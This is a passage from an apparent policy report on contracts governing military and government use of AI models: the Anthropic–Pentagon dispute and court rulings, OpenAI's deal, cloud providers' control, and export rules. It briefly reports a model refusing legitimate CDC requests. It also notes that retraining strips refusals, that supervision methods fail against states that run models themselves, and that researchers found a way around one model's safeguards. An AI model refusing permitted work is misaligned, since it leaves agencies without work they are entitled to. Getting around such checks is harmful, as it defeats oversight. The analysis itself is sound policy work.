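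Damages are a poor remedy for misuse of a model. If an agency promised a developer that it would not use the developer's model to track protesters, and then did, the developer might win its claim two years later. But it would struggle to show a financial loss, since the agency paid for the service. The protesters would have suffered the harm, and they would have no rights under the contract.

Other transaction agreements fall outside these rules. Congress lets the Defense Department use them for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that find ordinary procurement too burdensome. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply, so the parties have only the remedies they write into the agreement. A developer with enough bargaining power could obtain the right to suspend service as soon as it discovers a breach, while one in a hurry could end up with no useful procedure. These agreements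 are rarely published in full, so the public usually can't tell which remedies a developer has.

A developer usually has even less control when another company, called an integrator, builds the model into its own product. The integrator contracts with the government and has a separate commercial agreement with the developer. The department used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. That system proposed targets in the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. Anthropic's usage policy bound the partners that had agreed to it. If an officer ignored the policy, Anthropic might have had to complain to Palantir, which had little reason to confront an important customer on Anthropic's behalf.

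Ending the agreement can only prevent further misuse, and only if the developer discovers the first misuse, so it is a weaker remedy than it appears. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach from a leak or a news report.

Anthropic might not have been able to withdraw Claude from military use. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

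### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department got Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

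For a long time the department did not treat these two limits as a threat. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year other transaction agreement with the company, capped at $200 million. Google and xAI received agreements with the same cap that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and Lin described the correspondence as consistently respectful.

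On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general policy. His AI strategy memo required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth could impose this on the whole defence market without a vote in Congress because he was instructing his own department on what to buy.

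Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the government can't sensibly regard a company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

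Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He also forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do this.

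The department wrote its justification afterwards. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," although he had just described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security.

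### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

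The contract language it published is less strict than that list. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the limits mostly restate existing law and policy. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department writes that policy itself, and its main directive, from 2023, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force without requiring a person to approve each attack.

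OpenAI says the department couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting its rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published language supports this for the 2023 directive, which it cites by date, but its general reference to department policy has no date. Other parts of the contract may settle this. Tillipman argues that, without the full text, the public can't judge how well the contract holds the department to today's rules.

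The original limit on surveillance in OpenAI's deal was also weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which appears to allow monitoring under almost any constraint. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had been "rushed", and on March 2 OpenAI announced new language, which no legislator or court had asked for.

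The new clause provides that, consistent with "applicable laws" such as the Fourth Amendment and two national security statutes, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by using personal information bought from companies.

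#### "Consistent with applicable laws"

These words could mean that the prohibition adds to what the law already forbids, or that the system may do whatever the law permits. On the second reading, the clause adds almost nothing. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours this weaker reading, with the government interpreting the law. The digital rights group EFF warns that the government has often read "applicable law" loosely enough to justify mass surveillance and has fought to keep courts from reviewing it.

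However, the mention of bought information supports the stronger reading. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for domestic mass surveillance, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not need a warrant to use location data it had bought. If the clause permitted everything the department considers lawful, the words about bought data would have no effect, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a contract meaningless. So the amendment probably improved the contract on this point, provided somebody can get the department to accept the stronger reading.

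The clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, a US person is normally a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, so the clause would probably not protect a foreign student in Chicago.

#### "Intentionally"

The word "intentionally" matters most in incidental collection, where an agency watching one person picks up information about another. Suppose a military unit is monitoring a foreign arms dealer under Executive Order 12333, which governs much American intelligence work abroad. It collects his emails, including some from an engineer in Ohio who sells him pump parts. An analyst asks OpenAI's model to map the dealer's network and describe everyone in it. The model combines the emails with other records and produces a page on the engineer that lists his employer, travel and closest contacts.

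The engineer would reasonably call this surveillance. The department could answer that it intended to investigate the dealer and that the information about the engineer was incidental. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* points out that surveillance of Americans under the executive order generally rests on this distinction. On the department's reading, nobody has broken the contract. The second sentence doesn't help much, because "deliberate" raises the same problem as "intentionally".

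If the analyst then typed in the engineer's name and asked for everything about him, the department would have a much weaker defence. But a capable model makes that second request less necessary, since one search aimed at a foreigner can produce profiles of hundreds of Americans. A rule based on the analyst's intent therefore suits such a tool poorly. Tillipman suggests it would be better to define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results, or to require special procedures whenever such results appear.

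OpenAI also says the department has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement. The restriction is useful because those agencies collect much of the information, but it may not stop another part of the department from using OpenAI's model on information the agencies pass along.

### When the law allows a use and the model refuses

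OpenAI trusts its technical controls more than this wording. It provides the model only through the cloud and runs a "safety stack", a set of protections that includes software that detects forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances also work on the deployment. These controls might stop misuse before it happens, which a claim for damages can't do.

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not change the model or shut it down once it was on the department's systems. A monitoring tool scored each request for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new version, which the department would test before using.

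Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the danger that a supplier would disable its model during an operation. Technically, that danger seems greater with OpenAI, which can update the controls while the service is running. The department may have cared more about who interprets the limits. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets, while Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would apply regardless of how the government interpreted the law.

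A clause permitting "any lawful use" can still conflict with OpenAI's safety stack. The stack might block an analyst's lawful request, and the published language doesn't specify whether the clause or the stack should prevail. OpenAI could argue that permission to use a model for any lawful purpose isn't a promise that the model will carry out every lawful request. OpenAI also says it keeps full discretion over the stack.

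The department could cite the memo in which Hegseth tells it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording plausibly covers refusals built into a model as well as terms in a contract. Altman doesn't seem to think OpenAI's position is very secure. He told employees he hoped its models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

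OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and the department planned a working group with developers and cloud providers. But Hegseth's memo required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract by early July 2026. A developer that negotiated after that could ask for technical safeguards, as OpenAI had, but under the memo it could not keep a contractual ban on a lawful use.

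The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would resolve the conflict in the government's favour. As Tillipman describes it, the March 2026 draft would extend the "any lawful use" requirement to civilian contracts and forbid AI systems to refuse outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A developer that accepted the clause could not use its safety stack to keep a limit it had given up in the contract. The draft would also make the dispute more directly relevant to ordinary Americans, because civilian agencies handle their taxes, benefits and immigration cases.

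In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows why the government wants such a clause. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, so it shouldn't have to accept the public version's refusals. But the clause would be hard to apply, because every model reflects its developer's training decisions and the phrase "discretionary policies" doesn't make clear which of them a supplier would have to undo. Cautious suppliers would probably build a separate government version with far fewer refusals, removing even some that protect the agency from its own mistakes.

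### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Date and judges | August 27, 2026; Judge Rita Lin | September 25, 2026; Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
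| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

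Lin held that the older statute concerns hidden attacks, not a supplier arguing openly over contract terms. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for this suspicion, which would apply equally to many other technology suppliers.

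She also found that the department had denied Congress its small role in the process. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must tell certain congressional committees what milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not discuss this, so the committees did not learn whether he could have simply bought from someone else. The department's own rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

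On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. Lin set aside the designation and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, mainly because Anthropic had not argued it in enough detail.

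The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already sided with the government in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict.

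In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered only what a supplier does to a product's function. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

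The majority relied partly on the refusals at the CDC and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Both are fairly weak evidence about Claude Gov. The CDC was using a different version of Claude, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The worry about future versions is more serious, because Anthropic trains them and no test can cover every situation in a war. But the same worry applies to every developer's models, including those of the companies the department chose instead.

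In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

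The wording of the statutes explains most of the difference between the rulings. A company can "manipulate" its own product without being an "adversary" who wants to "subvert" a military system, so each court could be right about the statute it applied. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the older statute. The rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin thought the government would not have imposed such broad penalties without Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority thought the company's refusal of an essential contract term explained the exclusion. Lin's view fits the timing and language of the announcements better, but the majority's view has some support, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being blacklisted.

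The appeals ruling greatly weakens a supplier's bargaining position. A government that may buy elsewhere can already pressure a company, but this ruling also lets it keep that company out of other contractors' defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the department could now blacklist a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. A contractor thinking of refusing a term would have to take that possibility seriously.

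The exclusion has been powerful even though, as of October 19, the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database. Steptoe considers that posting necessary for applying the exclusion broadly, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to treat the restrictions as active.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case before the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections for suppliers and that the court ignored plain evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security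 Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept when two courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against a major supplier for its speech. Full-court rehearings are rare, but on November 20, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that this one was likely. The article cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

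A victory would free Anthropic from the designation, but the department would still not have to accept its two limits. Even Lin's order, Anthropic's best result so far, expressly allows the department to choose another supplier.

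## What do cloud providers decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models but rent much of the computing power that runs them. The cloud provider has its own usage policy and can refuse service, so it makes safety decisions that the developer may never hear about. In June 2020, for example, Amazon stopped letting police use its facial recognition service, Rekognition, and a year later it extended the ban indefinitely, though no law required it to do either. By early 2024, according to leaked documents, the Israeli army was using the same service on photographs of Palestinians.

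### What a host controls

If a bank wants to use Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon opens the account and checks who is paying. The bank's requests then go to computers that Amazon runs, where software can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the bank. Amazon's records show which services the bank uses, when and how heavily. If the bank breaks the rules, Amazon can close the account.

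Anthropic still decides a lot about Claude's safety when a cloud provider hosts it, because it trained the model to refuse some requests. But on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, model developers have traditionally had no access to customers' prompts. Microsoft has run its own filters and abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it hosts and let approved customers switch some of them off, so two customers using the same model can have different safeguards.

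The division changes when the customer is a government. A government cloud is a group of data centres that the provider reserves for public bodies and staffs with vetted people. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so outside companies can't easily watch or update what runs on it. The details depend on each contract, but control typically divides like this:

| | Commercial cloud | Government cloud | Classified network |
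|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits users | The provider, then the customer for its own staff | The provider admits the agency; the agency admits its staff | The agency, which also requires security clearances |
| Who can see how they use the model | The customer; the provider in part; the developer often not at all | The agency; the provider mostly sees volumes and bills | The agency, and cleared company staff if the contract lets them |
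| Who sets the safeguards | The developer in the model, the provider around it | The same companies, often with looser settings that the agency negotiated | The developer in the model; the agency usually has to accept any change |
| Who can cut off service | The provider or the developer | The provider, unless the contract forbids it | The agency; a company only if it kept technical control |

The last column varies a lot between contracts. At the Pentagon, OpenAI kept technical control of its model and Anthropic did not. An integrator such as Palantir adds another company to the chain.

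In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of supervising models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. But the ratings measure whether the technology exists, and they assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can also remove its built-in refusals, though not the filters a host puts around it. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the weakness against states is to be expected because a government that controls the computers can also control the logs.

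### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won Israel's Project Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in April 2021. Under it, they provide cloud and AI services from data centres in Israel. According to TRT World's *Project Nimbus*, Israel announced that the contract would serve "the government, the defence establishment and other entities". Google has claimed that the contract isn't directed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence.

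*Revealed*, a Guardian investigation (Davies and Abraham, 2025), reported terms of Israel's contract with Google and Amazon that neither side had announced. It drew on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a finalised version of the contract. According to The Wire, the terms forbid the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data, the company must secretly notify Israel. It does this by paying the Finance Ministry a sum that corresponds to the foreign country's telephone code, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*.

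Both companies denied any legal wrongdoing, and Google called the claim about a code "absurd", according to Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025). Google has maintained that its ordinary terms of service apply to Nimbus. If the leaked terms are accurate, that is true only in a weak sense, because Google has promised not to act on a breach.

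Israel's Finance Ministry handled the deal. It isn't clear whether the Knesset, the country's parliament, saw the terms on suspension before the ministry agreed to them, and the public learned of them from a leak more than four years later. Israel's government can stop any use of the service it dislikes. The US government could probably force a stop through sanctions or export controls. Google and Amazon apparently can't stop a use on their own without breaking the contract.

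In November 2026 the Guardian reported, based on a second leak, that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* adds that early in the war the army reportedly used the software to look for hostages as well as suspected militants. Soldiers also worked at Amazon's offices in Tel Aviv on improving facial recognition for Gaza, according to 444's *Guardian* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation. Nobody has established whether the army used the results.

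Amazon called the soldiers' visits routine contact with a customer, and said it cannot see exactly what customers do with its cloud. That second claim is a weak answer in this case, because the army had told Amazon about the planned upload, according to documents described in *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), an article strongly critical of the companies. If so, Amazon would have known the customer, the service and the number of photographs without opening any files. Not looking at customers' files is still a reasonable general policy, since few businesses would rent computers from a company that read theirs.

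### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had no such ban on suspending service, or none that stopped it. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's internal goal was a million calls an hour. Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to prepare airstrikes in Gaza and arrests in the West Bank.

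The arrangement reportedly grew out of a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit would store. The company's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but it either knew too little to enforce them or was unwilling to. In May 2025, three months before the report, Microsoft had announced that an internal review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

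On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had examined its own business records, without reading the ministry's files, and found evidence that supported parts of a report by journalists, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud provider can therefore learn a good deal about a customer from bills and emails alone, although Microsoft found this evidence only after the journalists told it where to look.

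No legislature took part in the decision. Microsoft alone could stop the unit from using Azure, and it did so within two months of the August report, faster than a parliament could have passed a law. But it kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit had moved the archive out of the Dutch data centre within days of the report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's refusal therefore made the surveillance less convenient but probably didn't end it.

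### Microsoft, G42 and the Emirates

In the third case, a government used a cloud provider to set conditions for a foreign company. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 would run its AI services on Azure, and Smith joined G42's board. American officials worried that G42's ties to China could give Chinese companies access to advanced chips or models.

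Microsoft and G42 therefore gave security assurances to both governments in what Microsoft called a first-of-its-kind binding agreement. The companies worked out the terms in close consultation with the governments, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, travelled to the Emirates to discuss them. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from officials and from Smith. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, check who its customers were, and keep Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train models. Smith said Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 breaks its promises.

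This gave the United States a form of control it couldn't easily have obtained by law, because Congress can't regulate an Emirati company's whole business. But Microsoft holds the direct remedy, and to use it would have to accuse a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion. The Commerce Department can also refuse licences for chips, which is probably the stronger control because G42 wants American chips more than it fears arbitration. The department approved further shipments of advanced chips for Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates in September 2025.

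Members of Congress could ask questions about the deal, but it did not need their approval. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained a month after the announcement that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. That July, he and another committee chairman asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42.

### The rules on renting computing power

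The US government has twice tried to make customer checks like G42's a general rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including the real owners behind a company account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

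The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, and the reports on AI training were based on Biden's 2023 order. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but hadn't issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then repealed Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports.

The government later turned to export controls. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they seemed free to rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there served customers in China. Baker McKenzie notes that in January 2026 the Commerce Department made customer checks and safeguards on remote access a condition for selling some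 chips to China itself.

On November 16 the department released an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small fraction of what leading developers use to train a frontier model.

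Companies have to do most of the checking:

- A chip exporter must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.
- A data centre operator must look past its immediate customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a Chinese company.
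- An operator that later starts serving restricted companies above the limit needs a new authorisation, even if somebody else imported the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to keep watching for such changes after delivery.
- An operator that was already serving them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.
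- An operator that provides computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, doesn't need a licence, but somebody must report the arrangement to the department.

The department decides whether to grant a licence, but it depends on companies to notice that they need one. This is hard when a subsidiary has a local name and a hidden Chinese owner. It is also hard for operators of data centre networks, who must add up the capacity of sites that share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest.

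Nvidia had already set its own limit earlier in November, when it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre that rented 40% of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company would meet Nvidia's limit but exceed the government's more than five times over. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia also requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

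The rule's legal basis is uncertain. As the dispute over Fable 5 showed, the department had traditionally kept cloud computing outside its export rules. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but which has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the authority for every part of its rule. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

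The executive used a regulation to do what the House had tried to authorise by statute, and the rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Congress may still pass a law. According to Lau and colleagues, legislators were circulating language in November for the annual defence bill that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

Even if the rule survives, it will do little for AI safety in the wider sense, because it requires companies to find out where a customer's parent company is based but not what the customer is building. A provider could comply while an American customer used its chips to train a dangerous model without safeguards. The rule also doesn't revive the 2024 proposal to identify foreigners who rent computers inside the United States.

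### How far to rely on providers

The best argument for relying on cloud providers is that they see things governments can't. Because they bill their customers, they know which of a million accounts has suddenly rented enough chips to train a large model. Ansari cites work by Lennart Heim and colleagues, who think providers could secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. There are also few large providers, and they can act quickly. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the government to restrict the model.

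Oversight by cloud providers works better for training than for everyday use. A training run of the size that worries governments involves an identifiable customer who rents many chips for weeks. Everyday use involves enormous numbers of small requests, many from other software, and checking them all would mean watching what ordinary people ask. Providers also can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers.

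Cloud providers' commercial interests are a more serious problem. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* describes documents, obtained by the Washington Post, in which a Google employee pressed for Israel's defence ministry to get more access to the company's AI and warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. A former employee later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Google had broken its published AI principles by helping a customer with an Israeli military email address use its Gemini model to recognise drones and soldiers in aerial images. Kıbrıs Manşet's *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle* reports Google's reply that it gave a standard answer to a general support question and that the account hardly used its AI services. Even if Google is right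 about that exchange, a salesperson who fears losing a customer to a rival is badly placed to judge whether the customer should have the product.

Providers also make decisions that affect people in other countries who cannot hold them to account. Microsoft, an American company, decided whether Israel's Unit 8200 could store Palestinians' phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. The Palestinians had no contract with Microsoft and no vote in the United States, Israel or the Netherlands. A provider's home government can also put pressure on it. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but several European governments began asking how much they should depend on American clouds.

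The providers have no public mandate for any of this, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord. Outside export controls, cloud providers also have far less guidance than banks, to which supporters of customer checks often compare them. Banks monitor their customers for the state too, but American law tells them what to report and to whom, protects them from lawsuits when they do, and punishes them when they don't. A cloud provider that notices a customer building something dangerous can investigate, call the authorities, close the account or keep renting computing power to the customer.

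## What can legislators and the public find out?

The pledges that AI companies have signed are public, but hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has read the agreements under which CAISI tests models, or the framework for early review that the White House completed in August 2026. The table shows how much legislators and the public can learn about each kind of arrangement through official channels.

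| Arrangement | Is the text public? | Must a legislature be told? | Can a public auditor examine it? | Does freedom of information law reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Yes | No | Only the government's part in it | Only the government's own records about it |
| British memorandum with a developer | Yes, by the government's choice | No | The National Audit Office can examine the ministry's side | Yes, with exemptions for security, confidences and commercial interests |
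| CAISI testing agreement | No, only announcements | No general duty | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine CAISI's records, but not the developer's | Yes, with exemptions for security and business information |
| Executive order of June 2026 and the framework made under it | The order is; the framework isn't | No general duty | GAO in principle, with weak tools if the White House refuses | Yes, but the government withheld the whole framework |
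| Pentagon "other transaction" agreement | Rarely in full | Only above $500 million | GAO can see the supplier's records in many agreements above $5 million | Yes, with heavy redactions |
| Cloud contract between two companies | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, though developers' detailed safety reports go to the European Commission | Only through the Commission's periodic reports on the AI Act | The European Court of Auditors can examine the Commission's work | Yes for the Commission's records, subject to confidentiality rules |

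The right to request records matters most when the text of an agreement is unpublished. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and a court can order their release unless one of nine exemptions applies. The act doesn't cover Congress, the president's closest advisers or private companies. Anyone can therefore request the Commerce Department's letters to OpenAI, but not the minutes of the OpenAI group that recommends whether to release a model.

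### Why the gaps exist

Trade secrets account for many of the gaps. FOIA's fourth exemption protects confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). An agency no longer has to show that release would seriously harm a company's competitive position. It can withhold information that the company keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer that hands over an unreleased model will ask for that promise. Officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can also face criminal charges, which gives them good reason to withhold information when they aren't sure whether it is protected.

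The benchmarks that the June order told agencies to write are classified, so outsiders can't read them. Publishing the test questions could let developers train their models to pass and could show attackers which skills worry the government most. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret threshold is strict or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

Contracts outside the standard procurement rules create another gap. The Pentagon can make an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype without first notifying Congress's defence committees unless it costs more than $500 million. Its 2025 agreements with AI developers were capped at $200 million each, below that threshold. The law also exempts some of the information that companies submit for such agreements from the Freedom of Information Act for five years. The Government Accountability Office can normally examine a supplier's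 records if the agreement is worth more than $5 million, with an exception for companies that have not recently accepted government audits in other contracts. Congress added that exception to attract firms new to defence work, as most AI developers were in 2025.

After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in February 2026, outsiders didn't know what legal form it took. Tillipman noted that the company used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and never identified the legal instrument.

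Memoranda such as the British ones are not subject to formal reporting because laws on reporting agreements mostly cover agreements between states.

The United States has a law that looks as if it might reach further. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the international agreements it makes. Since September 2023, an amended version has also covered important instruments that are not legally binding. Such an instrument must meet two conditions:

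1. The other side is a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. Non-state actors count, so a foreign company can qualify.
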